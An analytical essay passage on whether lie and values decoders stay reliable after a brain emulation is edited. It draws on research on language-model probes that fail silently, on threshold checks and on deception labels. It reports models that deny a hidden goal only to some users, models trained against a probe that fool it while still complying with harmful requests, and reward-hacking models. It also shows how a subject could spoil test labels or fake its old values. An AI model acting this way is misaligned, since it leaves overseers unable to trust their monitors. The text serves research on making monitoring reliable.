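An accuracy check compares the decoder's score with a known fact, such as whether a request is harmful or a statement is false. To find out whether the score still predicts conduct, operators need to compare it with what the edited person does. In the example above, they would have to give the person a real chance to carry out harmful requests to see that refusals had fallen from 95 to 40, because testing the decoder on a thousand more requests wouldn't reveal the drop.

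They could also change the signal directly and see whether behaviour changes. Jayabahu did this with the model that always lied to rivals, adding the direction that decoded the true digit to its activations. At most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful at the strengths and layers tested. In another model, which was lying on instruction, that direction decoded the truth better than the one learned from allies alone but had less influence on the answers. So the direction that best decodes a fact need not be the one that controls what a model does with it. The models still used the true digit, because they had to use it to give the wrong one consistently.

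With an emulation, operators could try such a change on a copy. If strengthening the decoded "disapproval" made the original refuse more often but didn't affect the edited person, the link may have weakened. But an artificial change might push the brain into a state that never occurs naturally, so operators would still need to observe ordinary behavior.

Those observations would have to cover the situations that matter. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of their models to steer business customers towards a particular cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with users on a free plan. The probe flagged 94 per cent of its false denials to business customers and only 2 per cent of the same denials to free users. They suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users. A tester who posed only as a free user would have seen good conduct and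 matching low probe scores, and would not have learned what the model was telling business customers.

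## Would a failed decoder show any sign of failure?

A linear decoder turns any list of numbers into a score, so it will keep producing scores after an edit has made them meaningless. The scores may also look confident. Logistic regression converts a score of −2 into an 88 per cent probability that an answer is honest. If an edit gave lies the same scores as honest answers, all around −2, the decoder would still report about 88 per cent for every answer.

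*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated version of this failure in safety classifiers for language models. The researchers added drift to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each text for the classifier. Drift of only 1 to 2 per cent in magnitude reduced balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both classes, to between 50 and 55 per cent. Guessing would get 50. The classifiers' average confidence was still 70 to 75 per cent.

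The number of alarms isn't much more informative. In the earlier worked example, a person who tells 10 lies in 10,000 statements sets off about 107 alarms. If an edit removes the signal without moving the honest scores, the number falls to about 100, a smaller change than the chance variation of about 10 between batches of statements. After the downward shift of 1.3 described earlier, there would be only about four alarms, two or three of them for real lies, so the decoder would seem to have improved, even to an operator who investigated every alarm.

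### What ordinary updates do to a threshold

Shire and Kim measured how inaccurate fixed thresholds become when developers release a new version of a language model. They trained linear probes to distinguish harmful requests from benign ones, and set each threshold so that 1 per cent of benign requests raised an alarm. They then applied the same probe and threshold to the updated model. They tested 16 public updates, two of them on a second set of requests as well, for a total of 18 cases.

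The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases, fell by at least half in one, and changed by less than a factor of two in seven. The largest rise, from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, came when the base model Mistral-7B became a chat model. The AUC fell by 0.0058 in that case and changed by no more than that in the others. At another layer of the same model, the false-alarm rate on XSTest's safe but harmful-sounding questions rose from 5 to 48 per cent.

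In all ten of these cases, the probe also caught more of the harmful requests. For the Mistral update, the share it caught rose from 40 to 79 per cent. This kind of failure is noticeable because somebody has to deal with the extra alarms.

The one fall, when the Mistral chat model went from version 0.1 to 0.2, was more worrying. False alarms dropped to about a twentieth of their old rate, but the share of harmful requests caught also dropped, from 74 to 37 per cent. The AUC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. Shire and Kim caution that they can't tell from a single case whether such failures are common or rare.

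Eight of the ten rises were in the first group of nine cases, most of which turned a base model into a chat model. The second group was mostly updates to existing chat models. But the researchers also changed how they fed text to the models between the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. The four cases that covered only the later steps of post-training changed the false-positive rate by less than a quarter, which fits Heidari and colleagues' finding that the direction moved once and then settled.

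In a separate experiment, Shire and Kim fine-tuned one model and found that training on safety examples threw the thresholds off by five to seven times as much as training on general instructions. The errors were larger after 25 steps than after 100 or 400. Each kind of training was run only once, so this could be a quirk. Still, an operator who edits a model in small stages shouldn't assume that the first stage is the safest.

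### A check that uses only benign examples

Duan's AUC criteria for a big drop or an unusable probe would not have flagged any of the 18 cases. Shire and Kim compared these criteria with other checks on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first group. They counted a combination as damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or at least halved.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
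|---|---|---|
| AUC criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of false alarms | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Test for any difference in scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The second check starts from the benign requests that set the original threshold, which the operator has kept. The operator runs them through the updated model and scores them with the old probe. The next step is to calculate the mean and spread of these scores before the update (*μ*₀ and *σ*₀) and after it (*μ*₁ and *σ*₁). If the scores follow a bell curve, the false-positive rate at threshold *T* has changed by a factor of

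[1 − Φ((*T* − *μ*₁)/*σ*₁)] / [1 − Φ((*T* − *μ*₀)/*σ*₀)]

The check raises a warning if this factor is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the earlier worked example, the threshold was 2.33 and honest scores had a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. If an edit raised the mean to 0.4 and the spread to 1.1, the estimated false-positive rate would rise from 1 to 4 per cent, a factor of 4, so the check would raise a warning.

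Counting the stored requests above the threshold worked about as well as the estimate, even though only about ten in 1,000 are above a 1 per cent threshold to begin with, and a number that small varies a lot by chance. The estimate uses all 1,000 scores but depends on their following a bell curve.

The last check in the table, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, checks for any difference between the old and new scores. It detected the most damage but also flagged nearly half of the harmless updates. Comparing the models' activations directly was no more reliable. On a standard scale where 1 means identical, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 had a similarity of at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the false-positive rate at the probe's chosen layer roughly tripled.

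An operator who finds that the false-positive rate has moved can reset the threshold using the same stored requests. In the first group of cases, this brought the average rate back to within 2 per cent of its target (for instance, 1.02 per cent instead of 1). The detection rate may not return to its old level, however. After the reset, the probe caught 35 per cent of harmful requests on the Mistral chat model, compared with 40 per cent on the base model.

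Shire and Kim also tried realignment, which had worked so well for Duan, and the AUC held up in every case. But with one way of fitting the map, the false-positive rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 comparisons, and with another it was off by that much in 13. Duan judged the repairs by AUC, which would not reveal errors in the false-positive rate.

For a lie decoder, the benign examples would be honest answers. The check would miss an edit that weakens, rotates or reverses the signal but leaves honest scores unchanged, because the factor would be exactly 1. The examples are also harder to reuse, since a benign request is still benign after an edit but honest answers have to come from the edited person. Operators could ask easy factual questions and treat correct replies as honest, but they would learn little about scores on subjects where the person had a reason to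 lie.

### Measuring instability in a brain-computer interface

In *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings*, Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate a cursor decoder's errors without knowing what the user intended. Their method, MINDFUL, measures how far recent brain activity has moved from activity recorded when the decoder worked well. They tested it on data from T11 and T5, two participants in the cursor studies described earlier. T11 had used a fixed decoder in 15 sessions over 142 days, and T5 in six sessions over 28 days.

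As a reference, the researchers took moments from the first session or two when the cursor was moving within 4 degrees of the right direction. They compared these with each later minute of use. For every moment they had nine numbers: the strengths of the five main patterns of joint activity, and the decoder's horizontal and vertical output at that moment and 20 milliseconds before. They then calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

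*D* = ½[tr(**Σ**₂⁻¹**Σ**₁) + (**μ**₂ − **μ**₁)ᵀ**Σ**₂⁻¹(**μ**₂ − **μ**₁) − *k* + ln(det **Σ**₂/det **Σ**₁)]

Here **μ**₁ and **Σ**₁ are the means and covariances of the reference, **μ**₂ and **Σ**₂ are those of the later minute, and *k* is 9. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the determinant, det, measures overall spread. If the two distributions have the same means and covariances, *D* is 0. For a single variable with a standard deviation of 1, moving the mean from 0 to 1 gives a *D* of 0.5, and doubling the standard deviation without moving the mean gives 0.32.

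The score tracked the decoder's errors well for T11 and moderately well for T5. Its correlation with the median error in the cursor's direction was 0.93 for T11 and 0.72 for T5. When the score left out the decoder's output, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.59. The one-minute windows overlapped heavily and came from only 15 sessions for T11 and six for T5, so the evidence is weaker than the number of data points might suggest.

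As Pun and colleagues point out, a decoder fails when the relation between activity and intention changes, and it wasn't obvious that activity alone would reveal this. In their recordings, activity and its relation to intention seem to have changed together. Sessions with a high *D* between them also differed more in which directions each electrode's signal favoured, which the researchers could measure only because they had the targets. The interface had already corrected for shifts in average activity, so *D* was reflecting other kinds of change.

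This may be partly because the users could see the cursor going wrong. Pun and colleagues suggest that the users might have pushed harder against the error or paused, which would have changed their brain activity further. A person who never sees a lie decoder's output wouldn't react to its mistakes, so the same method might give a weaker warning.

Operators would also have to decide how high a score should trigger an alarm. Scores reached about 2.75 for T11 but only 0.9 for T5, so each user would need a separate alarm level. Pun and colleagues propose setting it from earlier sessions with known errors, then adjusting it with the user's feedback. But the first operators of an edited emulation would have no record of past failures to set it from.

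A change in what the person is doing can also affect the score. When the researchers limited the reference to movements in one direction, *D* rose and generally tracked the errors less well. The score still worked for T11 with a reference recorded while he browsed the web, so the activities needn't match exactly. But if an edited person became interested in new subjects, a method like this might flag a decoder that still worked.

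### What unlabelled activity can't reveal

A more basic difficulty is that the same activity can mean different things. Suppose one of two patterns, A or B, accompanies each of a person's answers, and the decoder flags A. In the original test, half of the answers were lies, and A accompanied 90 per cent of the lies and 10 per cent of the honest answers. After an edit, A accompanies 74 per cent of all answers. At least three explanations fit:

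| What the edit changed | Answers that are lies | Lies the decoder misses |
|---|---|---|
| How often A occurs, while an answer with A is as likely to be a lie as before | 69% | 4% |
| How often the person lies, while A accompanies the same shares of lies and honest answers | 80% | 10% |
| Which pattern goes with lying, so that A now accompanies 10% of lies and 90% of honest answers | 20% | 90% |

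A longer recording wouldn't distinguish between the three explanations, because A would accompany 74 per cent of answers under each of them. The minds in the last two rows produce identical activity statistics with opposite meanings.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that even with perfect knowledge of the old labelled data and the new unlabelled data, nobody can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data unless some further assumption determines how likely each label is for each input. So no method of estimating accuracy without labels can work for every kind of change.

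The first two rows of the table illustrate the usual assumptions that avoid the problem. Under covariate shift, a given pattern of activity implies the same probability of a lie as before, and no new kinds of pattern appear. The operator can then reweight the errors from the original test according to how common each pattern has become. Under label shift, lies and honest answers each look the same as before, and only their proportions change. The operator can work out the new proportions from the unlabelled activity and reweight the errors to match.

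Either assumption might be reasonable for an unedited person who had only changed the subject or started lying more often. After an edit, an operator who made either one would be presupposing that some part of the link between activity and lying had survived, which is what the operator is trying to find out.

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method for estimating a classifier's accuracy on new data from its confidence. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old examples above it equals the classifier's known accuracy, then use the share of new examples above the same threshold as the estimate. On most of their image and text datasets, the estimates were off by less than 6 percentage points. When the new images came from subgroups missing from the training data, one version of the method had an average error of between about 7 and 18 points. Shire and Kim adapted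 the method to their probes, where it flagged only 48 per cent of the damaged cases.

Another approach is to compare several decoders with each other. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, show that one can estimate errors from unlabelled data if the input splits into three parts that are independent of each other once the label is fixed. For lies, this might mean three decoders that read different brain areas and make unrelated mistakes. If each is equally accurate on lies and honest answers, then

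(2*a*₁ − 1)² = *c*₁₂*c*₁₃/*c*₂₃

where *a*₁ is the first decoder's accuracy and *c*₁₂ is the share of answers on which the first two decoders agree, minus the share on which they disagree. If every pair agrees 82 per cent of the time, each *c* is 0.64, and 2*a*₁ − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8. The first decoder is therefore right either 90 per cent of the time or 10 per cent of the time, and the agreement rates can't settle which.

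Steinhardt and Liang acknowledge this limit with the example of a program that has learned to recognise the digits 0 and 1. If the two digits swapped definitions and nothing else changed, unlabelled data could not reveal the swap. Their method picks the more favourable answer, which is right as long as the classifier still does better than chance. An operator might rule out the 10 per cent answer because it would imply that the person lies most of the time, but this assumes that the edited person is usually honest. Three decoders in one brain would probably also make related mistakes, since an edit or a change in arousal could affect all three.

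### How many known lies a test needs

The alternative is to test the decoder on new lies that the operators know to be lies. If the true miss rate is *m* and the lies are independent of one another, the probability that the decoder catches all *n* of them is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 5 per cent, a decoder would catch 59 out of 59 only 4.8 per cent of the time. So if it does catch all 59, the operators can say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 per cent. To get it below 1 per cent they need 299 lies, all caught. In general, the number needed is

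*n* ≥ ln 0.05/ln(1 − *m*)

which is roughly 3 divided by the miss rate they want to rule out.

These tests are hard to pass. If the decoder misses one lie, the number of lies needed to establish the 5 per cent bound rises from 59 to 93. Even a decoder that misses only 1 lie in 100 has a 55 per cent chance of catching all 59. The decoder in the worked example, which caught 75 per cent of lies before any edit, would almost never pass. Its operators could only estimate how often it still worked. If it caught 75 of 100 new lies, for instance, they could be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least about two-thirds of lies.

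Refitting and retesting a decoder until it passes would defeat the purpose of the test. If operators refitted a decoder ten times and every version still missed 5 per cent of lies, there would be a 39 per cent chance that at least one version would pass a fresh test of 59 lies. Decoders also go out of date as an emulation learns, so one successful test wouldn't be enough. Monthly tests of 59 lies each would require 708 lies a year.

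The 59 lies need to differ in subject, motive and circumstances. Operators could restore a saved copy of an emulation and have it tell the same lie 59 times, but the recordings would be nearly identical and would amount to little more than one test.

The result also covers only the kind of lie tested. If operators ask an edited person to lie about the colours of 299 cards, and the decoder catches every lie, they have good evidence that it catches lies told on request about cards. It might still miss a lie the person tells to avoid another edit. Kumar's probe for instructed lies failed in a similar way on another kind of deception.

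## Can a decoder be recalibrated without knowing what the edited mind values?

An operator can run edited and unedited copies of an emulation side by side and compare every neuron's response to the same question, which nobody can do with a living brain. The operator can also apply the edit in stages or undo it by restoring a saved copy.

The copies' thoughts would soon diverge for reasons unrelated to how their brains encode anything. Operators would therefore get the cleanest comparison by resetting both copies to their starting states before each question and comparing them in the first second or so after it.

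All this makes it easy to find out how the activity has changed, but even a complete record of a brain's activity doesn't include labels for what the person values.

### How realignment could hide a change of values

Let **x**ᵢ be the original's activity for item *i*, and **x′**ᵢ the edited copy's activity for the same item. Realignment looks for the matrix **A** that minimises

Σ‖**x**ᵢ − **Ax′**ᵢ‖²

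and then applies the old decoder to **Ax′**. For a human brain's 86 billion neurons, **A** would have about 7 × 10²¹ entries, so operators would have to use a sample of neurons or add up the activity of groups. Even for 10,000 neurons it has 100 million entries, and it can usually match up to 10,000 pairs exactly. A good fit is therefore only informative on items that the operators left out of the fitting.

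Suppose one group of neurons represents how much a person approves of an act, the old decoder reads that group's activity, and an edit reverses every approval. With a single group, **A** is one number, and the best fit is −1.

| Act | Original | Edited copy | Edited copy after realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting a child | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Returning a lost wallet | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Tormenting an animal | −3 | 3 | −3 |

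The fit is perfect, and would be just as good on acts the operators had left out. But the edited mind enjoys tormenting animals, and the decoder now outputs the original mind's values for it.

A different edit could produce the same numbers by making these neurons fire for disapproval instead of approval and rewiring the rest of the brain to match, so that the person feels and acts as before. The realigned decoder would then be right. The recordings from these neurons and the map are identical in both cases, so they can't show which edit took place.

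An edit that removed approval altogether might be just as hard to detect. The person could presumably still recognise which acts help and which hurt, and in the original mind this recognition was closely correlated with approval. With more neurons, the fitting procedure could reconstruct the missing approval signal from this recognition, and the decoder would indicate disapproval of cruelty in someone who felt none. Restricting **A** to rotations would help only a little. If the two signals were equally strong and perfectly correlated in the original, the best rotation would still restore 71 per cent of the approval signal.

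Nobody seems to have published this argument about the values of an edited mind. The closest published work concerns model stitching, in which researchers train a small map to feed one neural network's internal activity into the later layers of another. If the combined network performs well, they often conclude that the two networks represent similar information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, show that this doesn't follow. They stitched networks trained on different tasks and kinds of data into image classifiers, and the combined networks still performed well. Stitching also worked when they replaced the first network's activity with clustered random noise, presumably because the map only had to carry each cluster to the right class. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) adds that the usual test checks whether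 the second network can use the activity, but not which features of the input produced it.

In language models, realignment restored every failed probe that Duan tried it on, but this doesn't answer the argument because those probes read properties of the input. A harmful request is still harmful after the model changes, so a map that restores the original answer restores the right one. When a decoder reads values, the edit may have changed the right answer. Duan also fitted the maps on different prompts from those used in the tests. This guards against memorisation but wouldn't help here, since the reversed approvals in the example follow the same rule for every act.

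### Fitting the map on neutral material

The obvious solution is to fit **A** only on things the person has no strong feelings about, such as shapes, sums and street names. If the edit rotated the whole code, a map fitted to this material would undo the rotation everywhere. A reversal of values would then remain visible in the decoder's output.

This assumes that the code for values moves along with the rest. Tsatsos found some support for that in language models, where most directions unrelated to safety rotated about as far as the safety direction. But two directions can rotate by the same amount in different ways. Those models had also been through general training, whereas an edit aimed at someone's values is the kind most likely to move the value code separately.

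There is also a mathematical problem. Suppose a second group of neurons represents an item's shape, and the approval group is silent for every neutral item in both copies. Write each activity vector as (shape, approval). The fitting data then require only that **A** leave shape alone, so every matrix of the form

**A** = [1 *a*; 0 *b*]

fits equally well, where the semicolon separates the two rows. The entry *b*, which determines what happens to approval, could be anything. A fitting procedure that prefers small entries would set it to 0, and the decoder would report that the person neither approves nor disapproves of anything. One that prefers to change as little as possible would set it to 1, and the decoder would report the reversed values. That would be correct if the values had reversed, and wrong if only the code had. Either way, the answer comes from a default setting.

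To learn how the brain's code for approval has changed, the operators need items that produce approval or disapproval, but the edit may have changed the person's mind about those same items. They might instead use feelings that the edit seems unlikely to have changed, such as a liking for sweet things or a dislike of pain. That is reasonable for an edit such as a small change to memory, but it requires another assumption, that the brain encodes a dislike of pain in the same way as disapproval of cruelty.

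Operators could still fit one map on neutral items and another on moral ones, then compare the decoded values. If these differed, something about the moral items would have changed separately from the rest. Operators would then have a reason to investigate, but they wouldn't know whether the values or the code had changed.

### Labels for honesty

Without a trustworthy map, operators need new labels. They could again use instructed lies, this time refitting the decoder on the edited person's answers. If the person cooperates, this would show that the decoder can detect lies told on request.

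To defeat the decoder, a person could spoil these labels by humming a tune in their head whenever they had to lie. Suppose the signal of lying has a length of 1, the tune adds a signal of 4 at right angles to it, and the noise has a spread of 1 in every direction. A decoder fitted to the difference between the average signals for lies and truths would mostly detect the tune. In the test it would have an AUC of 0.998 and catch 96 per cent of lies at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. When the person later lied without humming, the AUC would be 0.57 and the decoder would catch 2 per cent of lies.

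Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers trying to detect strategic deception lack examples they can confidently label. Strategic deception here means that a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. The labelling problem arises even when nobody is trying to cheat. A language model told to deceive may only be playing a part. A prompt may also change what the model believes, so that a statement that looks like a lie is sincere.

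They compare the problem with deception in animals. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play in the garden is harder to classify. It may understand what its owner will believe, or it may whine because whining has worked before. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, the second explanation becomes more likely.

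An emulation would allow a cleaner version of that test. Operators could give two copies the same reason to lie but tell only one of them that the listener already knows the truth. If the lie is strategic, the informed copy should have much less reason to tell it. Some of the doubts that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda raise also apply less to an emulated human, because it is less controversial that people have beliefs and intentions than that language models do.

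Better labels could come from facts that the operators control. They could show one copy an empty safe and another copy a full one, then give both a reason to claim that the safe is empty. If both say "The safe is empty", only the second is lying. The words are identical, so a decoder that told the two apart would have to be following what the person believes about that sort of fact, and the operators wouldn't have to ask anyone to lie. However, a person determined to pass could tell the truth whenever the operators might know the answer, which would leave the operators with no lies to use as labels. Some people might also suspect a trick and form no belief about the safe.

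Showing someone a fact gives a safer label for recalibration than planting the fact by an edit. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), researchers trained the language model Qwen 3.6-27B on false versions of facts, then used a linear truth probe to measure how strongly the true version still outweighed the false one inside the model. The more strongly the truth survived in a model that asserted the falsehood, the more misaligned the model became. A label such as "this copy believes the safe is full" could therefore be wrong because the edit had changed only what the person says. The researchers needed a decoder to detect this, but in an edited emulation the decoder would itself be under test.

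### Labels for values

Operators can arrange for a person to know something, but they can't set what the person cares about without making another edit. The nearest thing to a label for values is a choice with real consequences. For example, operators might offer the person ten extra hours of running time to keep or give to a stranger, and then carry out the decision. This is better evidence than a stated opinion because the person would have to give up the hours to appear generous. It establishes what the person chooses when they expect the decision to be carried out.

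But someone who remembers their old values can imitate them. Suppose that acting on the new values would gain the person *g* if the situation is real, and that being found out in a test would cost them *L*. If they think the probability of a test is *p*, it is worth acting on the new values only when

(1 − *p*)*g* > *pL*, or *p* < *g*/(*g* + *L*)

If being edited again would be nine times as bad as the gain is good, the person will reveal the change only when they think the chance of a test is below 10 per cent. Running many copies makes them less likely to reveal it. If operators run 99 tests for every real occasion, and the person can't tell which is which, a sensible person would put the chance of a test at 99 per cent. They would then reveal the change only if the gain were more than 99 times the loss.

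Copies do give the operators one advantage, because a person restored to a saved state can't remember earlier tests or learn from them. Many edits would also give the person no motive to hide anything. Someone with a better memory and unchanged values, for example, has little reason to game a test of generosity unless they fear an honest answer will look bad.

Operators could instead watch how the person behaves over months and label old recordings once the facts are known. For example, they could label a promise recorded in March as insincere if it is clear by June that the person never meant to keep it. These labels would connect the decoder to ordinary conduct more directly than any of the other sources. But they arrive late, so if the emulation is still learning, a decoder fitted to the March recordings describes the brain as it was in March.

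If a patient person behaves well for years because someone is watching, every recording from that time gets the same label. These recordings can't be used on their own to refit the decoder, which needs examples of both classes.

### Editing in small steps

Editing in stages, testing the decoder after each one and refitting it if necessary, might help to distinguish the two edits that looked identical in the table. Suppose approval of an act goes from 1 to −1 in ten equal steps. After five steps it is 0, and the person responds to comforting a child in the same way as to tormenting an animal. If the code were rotating instead, the signal would stay at full strength and turn by 18 degrees at each step, so a decoder fitted at one step would still pick up 95 per cent of it at the next. An operator who saw the signal fade would therefore have reason to suspect that the person had changed, and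 not just the code.

That warning would be visible in the raw activity, but a flexible map might hide it by reconstructing approval from recognition. The warning also isn't conclusive, because approval might fade halfway through a harmless recoding, when some neurons would be using the new code while others were still set up to read the old one. The person at that stage could differ from both the original and the finished version.

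Operators can also miss a large change if they compare each version only with the previous one. If an alarm goes off only when approval changes by more than 0.3 in one step, ten steps of 0.2 will reverse approval completely without setting it off. Comparing each version with the original would reveal the accumulated change, but this needs a decoder that is valid for both, and the operators don't yet know whether they have one.

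Experiments with language models show that repeated refitting can keep a decoder working when the labels stay valid. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers updated their probes after every training step. New probes fitted at the end had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to those on the original models. The researchers used the same stored texts throughout, and a harmful text is still harmful however the model changes. But the dishonest texts were examples of dishonesty in general, so the high AUC doesn't show that the probe would detect a lie the retrained model chose to tell.

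Using the decoder's output to choose between possible edits makes that output weaker evidence. In the same experiments, models trained against a fixed probe learned to satisfy it while still complying with harmful requests.

### Training one decoder on many edited copies

If operators made hundreds of copies with different known edits, they could train a single decoder on all of them. It would have to rely on whatever stayed the same when the code changed, so it might also work on the next edit.

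Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried something similar with language models. They built 682 variants with known behaviours, such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single small correction to the weights, called an introspection adapter, that makes a variant describe its own behaviour. The method relies on the same assumption, that what the adapter learns from known variants will carry over to new ones, although the adapter isn't a linear decoder.

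One test used 56 models with concerning behaviours that their makers had trained them not to admit. An automated investigator using the adapter identified the behaviour 59 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent with the next-best tool. But the adapter also produced many false reports, often describing behaviours from its training set in models that didn't have them. Another model had been trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The adapter revealed 16 of its 52 behaviours, including one that nobody had trained directly, but never the aim behind them. An emulated person's habits might likewise be easier to read than the values that explain them.

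On a smaller model, training on seven categories of behaviour instead of one raised the success rate on similar new behaviours from 20.5 to 64.4 per cent. On the 56 concerning models, the rate rose from 1.9 per cent with one category to 10 per cent with five, then levelled off.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested an adapter of this kind on eight other fine-tuned models, seven of them with a hidden behaviour. The share of correct reports ranged from none to all, depending on the model. Where the adapter failed, it described some wrong behaviour more than 95 per cent of the time. Their own method, which trains a separate adapter for each model from the data used to fine-tune it, detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the false reports. An operator could copy this approach if the edit consisted of further training,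 but there would be no training data to use if the edit changed synapses directly.

In both studies, the researchers mostly knew which behaviour they had planted. Edits can also have unplanned side effects, which Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) looked for in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They downloaded 213 models that other people had fine-tuned and measured how each one's compliance with harmful requests differed from its original's. They used these measurements as labels to train an adapter and ordinary probes to detect whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category, such as fraud. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for models based on Qwen3-14B and then for those based on Gemma 3 12B.

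| Test | Always giving the commonest answer | Probe | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 64.6 / 53.7 | 66.4 / 50.9 | 72.6 / 60.6 |
| Familiar models, new categories | 43.7 / 45.0 | 64.8 / 64.7 | 66.9 / 61.2 |
| New models, new categories | 48.4 / 51.0 | 45.0 / 47.1 | 56.3 / 51.9 |

The probes did well on new categories in models they had seen, but on new models they were hardly better than always giving the most common answer, and sometimes worse. That strategy is useless in practice because it never identifies the models that changed differently from most. On a score that gives the three answers equal weight, the probes and the adapter both beat that strategy, but when both the Gemma models and the categories were new, neither was clearly better than answering at random. An edited emulation would be a new model, and the value its operators were worried about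 might well be in a new category.

Training on variants also moves the labelling problem earlier, because someone has to know before training that the copy labelled "cruel" is cruel and that the copy labelled "kind" isn't pretending to be kind.

The copies may also have moral claims. If an emulated person can suffer, building hundreds of variants means creating hundreds of people, some with deliberately damaged characters, and then switching them off or resetting them. The original person's consent might not cover someone whose values the operators have changed. The same concerns apply on a smaller scale to every test that restores a saved copy, and they could limit how many labels operators are entitled to collect.

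### Is the whole procedure circular?

The strongest argument that recalibration is possible starts with detecting lies. Operators can show copies of the edited person different facts, give them reasons to lie, and label the resulting lies without anyone's cooperation. They can use these lies to refit a lie decoder, then ask the edited person about their values and check the answers with it. If the person says they disapprove of cruelty and the decoder detects no lie, the answer can serve as a label for refitting the values decoder. Operators can also check the answers against months of ordinary conduct and choices that require sacrifice. To pass all these checks while hiding their values, the person would have to keep track of what the original would have done, and that effort would leave traces in the brain, where every neuron is recorded. The operators also know what they edited, and most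 edits would give the person no reason to deceive them.

A critic could object that the checks are less independent than they look. Suppose each of four tests would miss a change in values one time in five. If their errors were unrelated, all four would miss it once in 625 cases. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the edit also gave the person both the wish and the ability to pass every test, the chance that all four miss it is slightly over 10 per cent. Labels from requested lies, choices and conduct all depend on the person's motives. To trust those labels, the operators have to assume that the edit left the motives unchanged, which is what the decoder of values was supposed to check.

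The critic's case is weaker for honesty, because the contents of a safe don't depend on anyone's motives. Operators would still have to catch the person lying, but every false answer about the safe would give them a usable label. The critic seems to be right about values, though. Using the lie decoder to recalibrate the values decoder assumes that lies about one's own character look like lies about safes, and Kumar's probes failed when the kind of deception changed. It also assumes that people know their own values. Someone who sincerely but wrongly believed that they still cared about others would pass the lie test, and the operators would then train the values decoder on a false label.

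Smith, Chughtai and Nanda reach a similar view about AI systems. They discuss five workarounds for the labelling problem, including testing for false statements instead of deceptive intent and studying naturally occurring deception. They think all five are useful but none is sufficient alone.

Operators could weaken the motive to cheat by promising that nothing bad will follow from an honest answer. This makes *L* zero in the formula for choices, so the person has no reason to hide the new values. But the person would have to believe the promise, and operators would find the promise hard to keep if they learned that the person had come to enjoy cruelty.
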